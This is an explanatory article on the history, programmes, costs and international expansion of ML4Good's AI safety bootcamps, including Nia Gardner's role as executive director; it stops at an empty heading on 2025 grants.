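# How ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps spread from France to other countries, and Nia Gardner's part in it

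## What ML4Good is, how it began in France, and who Nia Gardner is

ML4Good, short for "Machine Learning for Good", is a non-profit that runs free residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It started in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, a French organisation that tries to direct scientific research toward urgent global problems. It has since run or announced camps elsewhere in Europe and in Latin America, Asia, Africa and Canada. Nia Gardner helped organise a German camp in 2023. By late 2024 she was executive director of the separate organisation that the founding team was setting up to run the camps.

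### What happens at a camp

About 20 people live and study together at each camp, which lasted ten days in the early years and eight in 2026. ML4Good provides tuition, accommodation and meals, and all teaching is in English (ML4Good, 2026). Participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it. Carolina Oliveira, one of ML4Good's two full-time employees in 2025, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that this help was capped at €180 a person. ML4Good also asks participants to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation before the camp starts.

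A regional camp typically drew 130 to 150 applications, Oliveira said. Staff interviewed about 40 applicants and accepted about 20. They added the interview, which lasts about 15 minutes, fairly recently. They used to rely on a written form alone, until applicants began using language models, which are good at writing statements of motivation. Interviewers consider technical background but give more weight to plans and intentions.

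The first camps were for French university students. EffiSciences wanted the students to go on to research projects, and advertised for mentors to supervise groups of one to three for an hour or two a week over about three months. By 2025 ML4Good was also looking for people with jobs. Oliveira told Gaspar that the board expected advanced AI to arrive sooner than it had previously thought, and wanted people who could contribute right away, without doing several fellowships first. Oliveira also said that it is harder to place graduates in a variety of posts if they are all academics. Applicants in 2026 needed to have already taken a first step, such as an introductory course or a good deal of reading.

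The daily programme has changed over the years. In *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet describe the early French version, in which two teachers taught 16 to 20 trainees at a lodge in the countryside, with about seven hours of technical sessions a day at the start of the camp. Trainees began with PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and worked up to building from scratch a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They also learned the basics of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network). Evenings were for talks and a digest of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on AI risk. EffiSciences' plan for one early camp set aside day five for reinforcement learning, with the afternoon free, day six for interpretability, and day seven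 for a review of safety research and a discussion of rival research agendas. From day eight, participants worked on a project of their own choosing.

By early 2024 ML4Good was advertising seven days of deep learning, with some conceptual material, and three days of safety literature, with career planning and one-to-one mentoring at the end. A participant in that year's German camp, though, reported in *Reflections on ML4Good* that technical and non-technical content each took about half the time. The coding exercises included rebuilding GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The non-technical half was mostly discussion groups on topics such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how governments might regulate it. The participant wanted more technical content and fewer feedback forms. Another participant, in a note titled *ML4Good*, recalled eleven days of sessions from nine in the morning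 to seven in the evening. That group was mostly computer scientists, with some physicists, policy makers and behavioural scientists.

The bootcamp does not turn participants into researchers. The participant in Germany doubted that ten days could make anyone "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety, and most valued the chance to think about what to do next, followed closely by the friendships. The organisers held much the same view when they designed the camp. EffiSciences took its technical programme from MLAB, a three-week bootcamp run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and shortened it to ten days. Dana and colleagues justified the cut by arguing that most of the effect comes from getting people started in the field, and that further technical teaching can wait for study groups and hackathons.

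### The technical and governance tracks

Every ML4Good camp was technical until the summer of 2025. The programme now has two tracks. The technical track is for people with some technical background who want jobs that require technical safety expertise. The governance track, called "Governance & Strategy", is for people heading into policy, strategy, operations, media or field-building (bringing more people and organisations into AI safety).

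The first governance camp ran from 17 to 27 July 2025 in France. ML4Good (2025) required no technical knowledge and sought people from varied backgrounds, as long as they lived in Europe and were highly motivated. The announced programme kept the structure of the technical camps, including the project and career advice, but replaced the coding with policy analysis, public speaking practice, and workshops on governance frameworks and the ways AI could cause harm. Oliveira told Gaspar, while the curriculum was still in preparation, that around 40% of it came from the technical curriculum. She hoped to attract think-tank staff, people with government experience, and "super-connectors", people with unusually wide networks.

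ML4Good said little publicly about why it added the track, except that it wanted to build the skills needed for governance work. The idea was at least two years old by then. In 2023, Dana and colleagues had noticed that the technical camp was useful to people interested in governance because it taught them how AI systems work, and they planned governance versions of several EffiSciences activities. The later push to fill a wider range of jobs probably helped too, since a camp built around writing neural networks will turn away most lawyers and civil servants, however motivated they are.

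### From EffiSciences to a separate organisation

EffiSciences began in January 2022, and the first ML4Good camp took place in France that year. Oliveira told Gaspar that the founder tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp to find out what would get people engaged in AI safety for the long term, and that the bootcamp proved the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to the field full-time. This is the organisation's own account, and Oliveira was not there at the beginning.

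There are some numbers behind it. Dana and colleagues published a self-assessment in mid-2023, after about a year of work, with results for each kind of activity. Their main figures are these:

| Activity | Events | People reached | Result counted by EffiSciences | Cost given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good camps in France | 2 | 36 | 16 highly involved in AI safety | about €900 per participant |
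| Educational hackathons | 2 | 150 | 3 highly involved | about €12,000 |
| University course | 3 | 40 | 5 looking to learn more, 2 to teach the course | none |
| One-day trainings | 3 | 45 | none | €100, for food |
| Talks | not given | 250 | about 10 still in contact | none |
| Self-study groups | 4 | 20 | "did not work well" | none |

Sixteen of the 36 camp participants (44%) became highly involved, against 2% for the hackathons. The gap is smaller per euro spent. At €900 each, the 36 participants cost about €32,400, or roughly €2,000 for every person who became highly involved. The equivalent for the hackathons is €4,000, if the €12,000 covers both of them. On that basis the camps cost about half as much per highly involved person, but the hackathon figure rests on only three people, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio considerably. Dana and colleagues do not break down the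 €900 or put a price on volunteers' time, and they mention that camps take a great deal of work. The assessment does not cover online courses, which Oliveira included among the things tried.

EffiSciences defined "highly engaged" generously, counting people who were still studying or writing blog posts as well as those who did internships or policy work. To correct for this, it estimated how much full-time work its activities had added that would not have happened otherwise. The estimate for the two French camps together was 7.4 full-time equivalents, or 3.7 per camp. This was the organisers' forecast of what their own alumni would do in the coming months. The camps' effect is also hard to separate from the effect of selection. Camps pick motivated people, and EffiSciences regarded its one-day trainings as a good filter for the camps, so some participants arrived already partly persuaded.

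Comparing attendees with similar people who did not attend would help to settle the matter, but such comparisons seem to be missing across the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 training and fellowship programmes, not including ML4Good, and found that none had published any comparison group. Thomas-Walters suggested looking up what became of applicants who narrowly missed a place. ML4Good could do this with the 20 or so people per camp who reach the interview but get no further. The EffiSciences figures do support the more modest claim that the camp produced more committed people per event than anything else the team tried in its first year. That was reason enough to repeat it, and the team was already offering teachers, notebooks and logistical advice to groups abroad.

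Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-wrote the 2023 assessment with two others, did the most to shape what the camps teach. Oliveira called him the original curriculum creator. In his biography, he describes himself as a former head of AI at EffiSciences who organised and led the bootcamps. He had also been a teaching assistant at MLAB in Berkeley and at ARENA, a more technical programme in London, and the camps borrow material from both. He may well be the unnamed founder in Oliveira's story. He writes in his biography that he "funded" ML4Good, which looks like a typo for "founded".

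Segerie now heads the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris organisation for AI safety research, education and policy work that he and others from the EffiSciences circle launched in March 2024. This is why accounts of ML4Good's origin mention two organisations. ML4Good names EffiSciences as its parent, while CeSIA wrote in late 2024 that "we" had created the bootcamps, which is true of the people involved but not of CeSIA as an organisation. In the same post, CeSIA announced that a dedicated organisation would take over the camps and run more of them. Oliveira recalled that until then people had managed ML4Good one camp at a time, probably at a higher cost per camp, because nobody had set up routines. In *ML4Good*, a one-line entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Jack_S (2026) describes the new organisation as based in France. Segerie was still supervising the curriculum in August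 2025.

### Nia Gardner

Gardner first appears in the 2023 assessment, where Dana and colleagues write that EffiSciences was organising a camp in Germany with her, Yannick Mühlhäuser and Evander Hammer. In late 2024, CeSIA thanked her among its collaborators as "Executive Director of the ML4Good new organization", but it is unclear when she took up the post. In the first half of 2025, Oliveira told Gaspar that everyone at ML4Good except "Nia and me" was a contractor, which made the two of them its only permanent staff.

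Gardner has published very little. Only one text can be attributed to her with some confidence, a 2024 call for partner organisations, organisers and teaching assistants, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name "Nia". The post gives no surname, but it uses "we" for ML4Good throughout, and a Nia who was recruiting partners for ML4Good in 2024 is almost certainly Gardner. It describes what the organisation wanted and contains almost nothing about her. Oliveira, Segerie and their colleagues wrote the fuller explanations of why ML4Good does what it does. These express their own opinions, though Gardner may agree with all of them.

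In August 2025 ML4Good advertised for someone to run the organisation. The advert, *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director* (2025), offered £60,000 a year for full-time remote work. It set a deadline of 27 August and gave nia@ml4good.org, apparently Gardner's address, for questions. The director would manage staff, accounts and fundraising, decide which regions should get camps, and oversee each camp from outreach to the event itself. The duties also included grocery shopping and fixing the internet. The job did not require extensive knowledge of AI safety, because Segerie and the technical staff would handle the content.

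The double title meant that the new hire could either replace Gardner as executive director, assuming she still held the post, or work beside her as co-director. ML4Good did not explain which it preferred or why it was hiring. Oliveira left the organisation between giving her interview and its publication, so the vacancy may have had as much to do with her departure as with any plan of Gardner's. It is also unclear who got the job. ML4Good's calls for its spring 2026 camps and for those that summer and autumn do not name a director or mention Gardner, so she may still be running the organisation, may be sharing the post, or may have left.

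## Germany, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe: the first camps outside France

When ML4Good began holding camps abroad, it was still a project of EffiSciences, not a separate organisation. It relied on groups in other countries to receive the grants and, in Britain, to house the participants.

### Germany

Open Philanthropy, the US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the German camps through Effective Altruism Germany, the national organisation for a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. It gave the organisation €37,098 in June 2023, presumably for the camp that Gardner helped to organise that year. It gave another €53,000 for a ten-day camp in May 2024, according to *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024), an entry in the grants list of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the grant-maker's money. The second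 grant was meant to help people early in their careers learn about machine learning and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

The 2024 German camp had many more staff than the early French ones. In *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant counted 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook, all in "a giant house in the middle of nowhere Germany". There was one teaching assistant for every five participants, compared with one teacher for every eight to ten at the early French camps.

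If the grant paid for the whole camp, it came to €2,120 per participant, more than twice the €900 figure that EffiSciences gave for its first camps. The additional staff may explain part of the difference, and the two figures may not cover the same costs.

The participants, most of them from across Europe, included students, researchers, philosophers, linguists and people who had founded several companies. They worked in pairs on coding notebooks, which the participant compared to a lighter version of ARENA's. Afterwards "a lot of people" applied to programmes such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, or formed teams for hackathons. This fits the organisers' aim of getting people started, but the participant gave no numbers, and applying is only a small step. The only drawback the participant mentioned, jokingly, was a backlog of podcasts, papers and fantasy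 novels that the others had recommended.

### The United Kingdom

Open Philanthropy gave Dandelion Labs £82,300 for two camps in the United Kingdom, which a team called ML4Good UK ran. The grant was probably for the two camps of 2024, held from 28 March to 7 April and from 31 August to 10 September. Both took place in Blackpool, in north-west England, at CEEALAR, better known as the EA Hotel, a residential centre for people doing altruistic work. At the exchange rate of the time, the grant came to about $52,400 a camp, close to the $57,000 for the German camp that year.

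The March camp kept a link to France through Segerie, who was one of its three guest speakers. Most participants came from other European countries. Sessions ran from nine in the morning to nine in the evening almost every day, with lectures and coding before lunch and small group projects in the afternoon.

At least three participants published accounts of the British camps, and all of them recommended the camps. They especially praised the other people there. One participant in the March camp had taken an online course on AI safety two years earlier, become defeatist and dropped the subject. None of this person's friends or colleagues knew about the issue. After ten days among people who all thought AI safety was important, working on it felt normal instead of weird.

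This may be the most useful thing a residential camp can do for someone who already knows the arguments. It could also be a sign of group pressure. Another participant in the same camp thought the mix of people helped prevent that, because some already had jobs connected with effective altruism while others had never heard of it or of the alignment problem. The teachers also took care not to impose their opinions in discussions.

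Both of these participants came away more interested in governance than they had expected. One had assumed that a technical background was of little use in governance, but left with several ideas for contributing. The other decided that governance was more likely than interpretability to reduce the worst risks soon. This participant also complained that interpretability still took up a large part of the syllabus, even though the teachers did not think it was the best route for most technical people. Some technical participants were moving towards governance a year before ML4Good opened a track for it.

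The main complaints in March were about workload. One participant found the later sessions of each day often less productive, and advised others to keep a day or two free afterwards to recover. The other reported that many participants, perhaps most, struggled emotionally during the ten days, and that impostor syndrome was common. This participant did not blame the teachers, but wanted some mental health support. The preparatory work was also too broad and too long for most participants to finish.

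The teachers collected feedback every day and spent an hour or more each evening discussing it. By September the programme was lighter and the day ended at half past seven. Preparation was still a problem, and a participant in the September camp asked for someone to check on people's progress before they arrived. The same participant thought some technical sessions were too hard for part of the group and suggested parallel lectures at two levels. The participant liked CEEALAR, which had a small gym, musical instruments and "pretty good vegan food", but would have moved the camp out of Blackpool.

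These accounts are closer to testimonials than to evaluations. The September participant wrote theirs in a writing group that formed at the camp, and fellow participants reviewed at least one of the March accounts before it was published. People who disliked the camp had less reason to write anything, so the complaints are more informative than the praise, especially when people at different camps made the same complaint. The accounts also helped with recruitment. One reader applied to the 2025 French camp after reading a report from Blackpool, and later commented that the organisers had dealt with some of the report's criticisms.

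### From national to regional camps

In the summer of 2024 ML4Good was still advertising a "UK Bootcamp" and a "Germany Bootcamp". The next year it named its European camps after regions, starting with ML4Good West Europe, from 16 to 26 May 2025, and Central Europe, from 6 to 16 June.

The change was smaller than the names suggest, because the "national" camps had already drawn most of their participants from all over Europe. But ML4Good now told people which camp was theirs. *ML4Good West & Central Europe* (carolinaollive, apparently Oliveira, 2025) directed the western camp at a long list of countries, from Portugal and Ireland to Austria and Malta. Under this system, small countries did not need camps of their own, which they could hardly have filled every year.

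A reader asked whether the western camp was open to people from Germany, which did not seem to be on the list. ML4Good replied that it would accept them, but expected to run a separate German camp by the end of the year, although this was "still to be decided". It is unclear whether that camp took place.

ML4Good's *Autumn '26 Re-application*, a form for people who had won a place at an earlier camp but could not attend, gives two reasons for the regional system: reducing travel and building "regional connections and communities". Participants pay their own fares, so less travel saves them money. The effect on communities is harder to judge. A regional camp gives its graduates contacts in several countries, but it may leave them with few or none in their own city, where they would need them for a study group.

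Switzerland and Italy also appear in ML4Good's lists of countries where it has run camps, but the lists do not include hosts. Switzerland was listed by March 2025. Italy first appears later, in ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, a call for applications that closed on 21 May. One of the two regional camps that spring may have been in Italy, which would explain why it was added then.

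ML4Good kept the regional names in spring 2026, when it again offered camps in Western and Central Europe, and it announced four more European camps for that summer. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* describes some of the participants at one camp. Its author was an Indian project manager who lived in Germany, had no background in machine learning and had found the camp on a job board. The other participants included lawyers, former consultants, policy researchers and a few people from outside the West.

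The Lyon camp covered how developers train and test language models, the EU's AI Act, and the newer laws in California and New York. The project manager had expected everyone to argue for regulation and was surprised by how much people disagreed, including on whether the field was too closely tied to one philosophical tradition. Some of the harder material was too much to take in, but the project manager left planning to apply for a fellowship in EU AI policy.

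### The seminar for lawyers

In September 2026 ML4Good ran the European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, a five-day course in East Sussex, in southern England. It was for people who already had senior jobs and were not looking for new ones in AI safety, and 19 legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions attended. ML4Good's partner was EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety.

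EquiStamp's clearest contribution was its head of legal, Katalina Hernandez, who helped lead the seminar with her employer's backing. In *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, Hernandez (2026) writes that she had earlier built a programme for the responsible use of AI at a joint venture of the consultancy Accenture, and had organised training in the basics of AI safety for corporate staff. ML4Good had started with coding camps for students and would have found it hard to supply this experience itself.

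The seminar followed an advanced AI system from training and evaluation to safeguards and use in agents, which carry out tasks on their own. At each stage, it related the material to decisions participants make at work, such as which system to buy, how to assess its risks and when to doubt a vendor's safety claims. Hernandez and her colleagues looked for people with little or no contact with AI safety events or effective altruism, whereas ordinary ML4Good camps expect applicants to have made a start in the field.

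Before the seminar, Hernandez set out the reasons in *AI Safety Policy Needs to Train Legal Practitioners*. Once a law on AI passes, each company has to work out how to comply, and that job often goes to privacy and legal teams, who tend to know little about AI safety. In *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI safety researcher*, she describes speaking about technical AI safety at an event for privacy professionals, where the audience received her well but struggled to follow.

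She argues that the few people who understand both law and AI safety mostly go into policy work or help write standards, which leaves hardly anyone on the corporate side. A normal camp could make that shortage worse, because it offers career advice and encourages participants to change jobs. The seminar makes sense only if most of its participants stay in their current jobs.

Hernandez's main example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires many organisations to appoint an independent data protection officer. When European regulators examined more than 17,000 responses about this role in 2023, they found officers without enough resources, expertise or independence. She takes this as a warning about what happens to a good law when nobody prepares the people who must apply it.

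The example also weakens Hernandez's argument, because a commenter who works in data protection replied that these officers can only advise and that companies frequently ignore them. She agreed that this happens in practice. If so, teaching the officers about AI safety will improve their advice but won't make companies follow it. Hernandez puts more hope in lawyers who advise banks, telecoms companies and investment funds, because they can tell a client that the safest AI system is also the best one to buy. In her view, Europe has none of the leading AI developers, but its companies are large customers of theirs.

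Another commenter thought that this would take too long. They argued that if very advanced AI arrives within a few years, the outcome will depend on how a handful of developers behave, and a better-informed lawyer at a European bank has little influence on them. Hernandez answered that she was thinking about the medium term, whereas ML4Good's board wanted people who could contribute right away. The seminar partly fits the board's policy, because senior lawyers can use what they learn as soon as they return to work. But companies' buying decisions also need time to change what developers do, and there may not be much time if the board's own forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is right.

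## Brazil, Colombia, Singapore, South Africa and Canada: camps with partners outside Europe

ML4Good held its first camp outside Europe in Brazil from 18 to 28 July 2024. It partnered with the Condor Initiative, which already ran its own camps for Brazilian students.

### Brazil and the Condor Initiative

The Condor Initiative's main project was Condor Camp, a residential programme where university students discussed existential risk, the danger that something wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. FGV, a Brazilian university, sent at least seven students to an edition focused on AI safety. Two people from FGV who had attended earlier editions returned as a mentor and a facilitator. Open Philanthropy supported the programme in June 2023 and gave it another $652,465 in 2024, according to Good Ventures.

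Condor therefore knew how to find suitable students in Brazil and had former participants who could help. But it shared a major funder with ML4Good, so working together did little to make either organization less dependent on that funder.

ML4Good wanted applicants from Brazil and the surrounding countries who had some coding experience. This made its first camp outside Europe a regional one, ten months before it began naming its European camps after regions. In the planned technical programme, participants would rebuild GPT-2, as in Germany, and try reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. They would also spend an afternoon reading research and two and a half days on a project.

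The camp did take place. In a funding application later in 2024, Condor Camp listed "an ML4G for Latin American students" among the programmes its team had run. Neither organisation appears to have published how many people attended or what the participants did afterwards.

It is also unclear exactly who did what. ML4Good wrote that it was running the camp in partnership with Condor, while Condor wrote that it had run the camp. Condor probably had some part in staffing, because ML4Good told applicants for teaching assistant roles that Condor's team would be able to see their applications. The best guide to how they divided the other work is ML4Good's general offer to partners at the time.

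### Gardner's call for partners

When Gardner published her call, the Brazilian partnership she gave as her one example had not yet run a camp. She wrote that ML4Good wanted to reach more countries over the next year, including regions with few opportunities in AI safety. It had not yet decided which ones.

Gardner asked each partner for someone to work on operations with ML4Good. This person would help find a venue, publicise the camp in the country and attend it. In return, the partner would get a ready curriculum and access to experienced teachers and teaching assistants, so an organisation already thinking of running something similar would not have to develop it from scratch. She also hoped that the two organisations would learn from each other.

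Organisations and individuals who wanted part-time work could use the same ML4Good *Organiser Interest Form*, and Gardner stressed that filling it in committed nobody to anything. She was also open to other arrangements. She did not mention who would pay for a camp, choose the participants or support them afterwards.

She also didn't explain why regions with few opportunities should come first. Her reason was probably that a camp makes the most difference where motivated people have nothing else to attend. Condor made a similar argument when it raised money for a camp in South Africa. It said AI safety outreach badly underserved talented people in Africa, and thought they would bring different perspectives to the field.

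Graduates in these regions also have fewer places to work on AI safety. In 2026 Latin America still had no university laboratory for technical AI safety, and its training programmes mostly sent people to institutions abroad. Condor reported that 4% of its alumni had positions in AI safety, 23% had done some research and 25% were working on community building. Building a community before there are many jobs may be the right order in a region where the field barely exists, but it is slower than ML4Good's board wanted.

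Condor also ran its own programme despite ML4Good's offer. In November 2024, four months after the Brazilian camp, it held a seven-day camp in South Africa for 24 participants. Career workshops, lectures and student projects made up much of the programme. Condor looked for students new to AI safety, so it may have thought ML4Good's more technical course would not suit them.

### Colombia and Singapore

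The evidence that the later camps took place varies a good deal:

| Camp | Dates | Local partner | Track | Did it take place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18–28 July 2024 | Condor Initiative | Technical | Yes, according to Condor |
| Colombia | 11–21 April 2025 | AI Safety Colombia | Technical | Probably |
| Singapore | 20–28 September 2025 | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Apparently technical | Yes, according to a participant |
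| South Africa | 17–25 April 2026 | AI Safety South Africa | Technical and governance | Unclear |
| Canada | 1–9 June 2026 | None named | Technical | Unclear |
| East Asia | Expected in 2026 | None named | Not given | Unclear |

The main evidence for a camp in Colombia is Oliveira's remark to Gaspar that camps cost much less in Brazil or Colombia than in the United Kingdom. She was probably comparing what ML4Good had spent, although she could have meant a budget. There seems to be no public account by a participant, and the size of the cohort is unknown.

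ML4Good accepted only people who were living in Latin America. It does not seem to have changed the course much for them or for its new partner. Apart from the place names, it described the Colombian programme in the same words as the Brazilian one. It did say it updated the programme between camps, so some sessions may have been different.

Colombia did have people for such a course. A hackathon on AI safety in the Global South had a hub in Bogotá, and 33 people came on the first day. Most of them had never done AI safety research, and the hub's organiser had never been to a hackathon.

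One participant in the Singapore camp, who believed it was ML4Good's first in Asia, counted 14 people. They came from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan. The group was smaller than usual, perhaps because of the cost of travel. ML4Good caps travel support at €180, and a flight from Japan to Singapore can easily cost more.

The main coordinator was Valerie Pang of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a co-working and events space for people in the field. Another local supporter hosted the second day at her place. The course followed the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook by CeSIA in Paris, and participants had to read its first three chapters beforehand. Guest speakers covered governance and start-ups. They came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, and Catalyze, which helps people found AI safety organisations.

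Days ran from 9 a.m. to 7:30 p.m., as at the later Blackpool camp. The first day was mostly hands-on technical work, and others had more lectures and discussion. Participants also commented in pairs on each other's career plans.

They had about ten hours over two days for the final project. The participant worked with someone else on the interpretability of language models that can process speech. Many of the others set up ways to hold one another to their plans for after the camp, such as applying for fellowships or starting local groups. This was sensible because they were about to go home to seven different places. The Hub could offer a desk and regular events to people in Singapore, but hardly to someone in Manila or Tokyo.

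The participant had been unsure whether to go into AI safety, and left thinking that a beginner could do useful work without a master's degree or a doctorate. The group was welcoming, and the participant wrote that an unfriendly one would probably have made them less inclined to work on AI safety. Participants in Blackpool reported much the same, so living among like-minded people seems to have had a similar effect in Asia, at least for one person.

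### South Africa, Canada and East Asia

For spring 2026, ML4Good offered a technical camp in Canada and both tracks in South Africa. South Africa was the only place where it offered both tracks on the same dates that season.

*Spring '26 bootcamps*, an AI-generated entry on an effective altruism website, names AI Safety South Africa as the South African partner. This is weaker evidence than an announcement by either organisation, but the partnership is plausible. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town for ten people, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The fellowship ended in April 2026, the same month as the planned camp.

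South Africa was also better prepared than Brazil's neighbours or most of South-East Asia, partly because of Condor's camp in November 2024. Condor had worked with AIS Cape Town, which may be the same organisation under an earlier name. According to Condor Camp, its participants later founded AI safety groups at two universities, Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Groups like these could send applicants to ML4Good and give its graduates a local community to return to.

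Condor's surveys also point to a shortage of local funding, which a camp cannot solve. Over the week, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to 8, while the number who worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. The students had probably learned enough about AI safety to notice how few people nearby would pay them to work on it. An ML4Good camp in the same country would face the same problem, especially if it recruited people who would have to give up jobs.

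The Canadian camp took longer to arrange. Oliveira told Gaspar in the first half of 2025 that ML4Good was planning it and expected it to cost more than average. ML4Good eventually scheduled it for June 2026. Canada's universities have been prominent in AI research for decades, so the country does not fit Gardner's original reason for expanding, but it is a much better fit for the later aim of quickly placing people in jobs.

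It is unclear whether the South African and Canadian camps took place. In its next call, for the summer and autumn, ML4Good (2026) gave no news of either. It gave dates only for camps in Europe and said it expected to add one in East Asia within a week. There is no public sign of a date or venue for that camp, and it is unknown whether it went ahead. In its re-application form for that autumn, ML4Good invited people with no camp in their region to register their interest.

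### India, the United States and the Philippines

In *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant in the 2024 German camp mentioned hearing of hopes to reach India, the United States and the Philippines. This was a passing remark, not an official plan, and Gardner named no future countries in the call from the same year. ML4Good does not appear to have announced a camp in any of the three by the end of 2026.

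Some Filipinos attended the camp in Singapore, and Americans could presumably apply to the one in Canada, because ML4Good accepts people who live "in or around" a camp's region. Indians had no obvious camp nearby. The participant's list of countries represented at the Singapore camp does not include India, and the Indian project manager at the Lyon camp was already living in Germany.

ML4Good's choice of countries suggests that a capable local group mattered at least as much as a shortage of opportunities. Brazil had Condor, Colombia had AI Safety Colombia, and Singapore had a new hub with members from several AI safety organisations. The places with the fewest opportunities tend to have no such group, and Gardner's model was of little use there unless an individual came forward to organise a camp. The United States has plenty of possible partners, but it also has longer and more technical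 programmes such as MLAB, so a short introductory camp would add less there.

### What partners bring and what still depends on ML4Good's teachers

Partners helped most with work that a small team in Europe could not easily do from a distance. Oliveira told Gaspar that reaching people outside ML4Good's usual circles was "a huge pain point" and that running several camps at once was very difficult. The South African camp overlapped with one in Western Europe, so somebody else had to be able to look after the venue and participants.

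Local groups solve only part of the recruitment problem, though. They know which universities to approach and how to advertise locally, but many belong to the same movement as ML4Good. FGV's students, for example, went to a Latin American effective altruism conference as part of Condor Camp. Such a partner can recruit new people in Brazil more easily than it can reach people unlike those the movement already attracts. Teaching in English further limits who can take part.

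A partner may be most useful after the camp. Oliveira said ML4Good did little follow-up beyond sending updates and holding occasional meetups at conferences. Graduates in Paris or London can find other groups to join, but those elsewhere may depend on whoever hosted them. Condor planned for this in South Africa by budgeting $8,000 for participants' projects and arranging for the Cape Town group to keep supporting them. Gardner's terms covered only the period up to the last day of the camp.

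ML4Good has continued to run the teaching itself. Every camp has at least one experienced teacher, Oliveira said, and some have a second who is learning to lead future camps. She linked this training directly to the expansion into South-East Asia and North America. Gardner had invited local people as well as travellers to become teaching assistants, which gave new regions a way to develop their own teachers. It is not clear how many regions have done so.

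ML4Good still recruits teachers centrally. It accepts applications all year and set a deadline of 22 November 2026 for camps in the first quarter of 2027. Its summer call presented teaching as eight days away from an ordinary job in AI safety. This is a good way to staff a single camp, but visiting teachers who fly home afterwards cannot run a study group there the following month.

Like ML4Good, Condor planned to rely on visitors for its South African camp, with four international speakers and only two local ones. Partners can also be as temporary as travelling teachers. Condor Camp has since wound down, so ML4Good would need someone else to host another camp in Brazil.

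## Staff, money and the number of camps

ML4Good had only two permanent staff, Gardner and Oliveira, and expected to run at least nine camps in 2025. People on short contracts did most of the work at each camp.

### Organisers, teaching assistants and teachers

In its 2024 call for partners, ML4Good asked organisers to work about 150 hours over four months, including the ten days of the camp. Camp days are long, so an organiser probably worked around 90 hours there and about four hours a week beforehand. The job could lead to a permanent one. The organisers of the British camps met at CEEALAR, which reports that one of them later co-founded ML4Good as a separate organisation.

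Teaching assistants (TAs) prepared for about 15 hours and then worked around nine hours a day, with some time off. They taught some sessions, led discussion groups and helped participants in the others. They did not have to be experts. ML4Good wanted a team with different strengths, and thought teaching was a good way for motivated people to learn the material.

Relying on beginners can raise costs, though, because a camp with new TAs needs more of them. Oliveira told Gaspar that some camps have two TAs and some have four. Two experienced TAs can be enough for 20 people, but two new ones would struggle, and much depends on the head teacher.

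Future head teachers train by co-teaching, but it is unclear how many camps they co-teach before leading their own. When ML4Good advertised for a director in August 2025, it listed developing teachers and TAs among the duties, so this work did not fall only to the people running each camp.

For its 2027 camps, ML4Good asks would-be teachers to name the main risks from AI and the best strategies for dealing with them, in up to 200 words each. It generally rejects answers written by a language model. Some technical teachers work at governance camps, and vice versa. ML4Good is also recruiting teachers for a bootcamp for people who want to found organisations, and for teaching on biosecurity (preventing dangerous disease outbreaks). These teachers will need different experience from those who run the coding sessions.

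By 2026 ML4Good had a programme director, who had worked on China policy, AI governance and animal advocacy in Asia. That background would be useful for a camp in East Asia. It is unclear whether this person got the job advertised in 2025, which had a different title. It is also unclear how many permanent staff ML4Good now has.

### What a camp costs

Oliveira gave Gaspar three budget figures, from which the cost per participant follows:

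| Camp | Budget | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | €30,000 | About 20 | About €1,500 |
| Cheapest mentioned | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| Most expensive mentioned | €40,000 | 26 | About €1,540 |

The most expensive camp cost hardly more per person than the average one. ML4Good had planned it for 30 people, but four places were empty. If all 30 people had come, it would have cost about €1,330 each. Larger groups need a bigger venue and more TAs, but a good part of the extra cost per person came from the empty places.

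The cheapest camp lasted eight days. At the same daily cost, a ten-day camp would have cost €27,500, so most of the saving may have come from the camp being shorter.

Staff, including the teachers, the TAs and sometimes a chef to cook vegan meals, are the biggest expense. Based on the hours in the 2024 call, three TAs and one organiser would together work more than 400 hours, not counting the head teacher. The venue is the second biggest expense, and its cost varies more by country. Oliveira described renting space in the United Kingdom as very expensive.

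These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier grants to local hosts. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* (2024) records €53,000 for a single camp, and the British grant came to about €48,000 a camp. Both are well above the €40,000 Oliveira gave as the historical maximum. The hosts may not have spent all the money, or may have used some of it for costs she left out. She also may not have known the older accounts well, since she joined after ML4Good had become a full-time organisation.

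Oliveira's figures probably leave out permanent staff as well, because she listed only the costs of running an individual camp. The director's advertised salary of £60,000 alone, spread over nine camps, adds about €7,700 per camp, or €380 per participant. Help with travel could add as much as €180 per participant, unless the camp budget already includes it.

An average camp probably costs closer to €2,000 per participant than €1,500. That is more than twice what the first French camps cost EffiSciences, which relied partly on volunteers.

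### The 2025 grants

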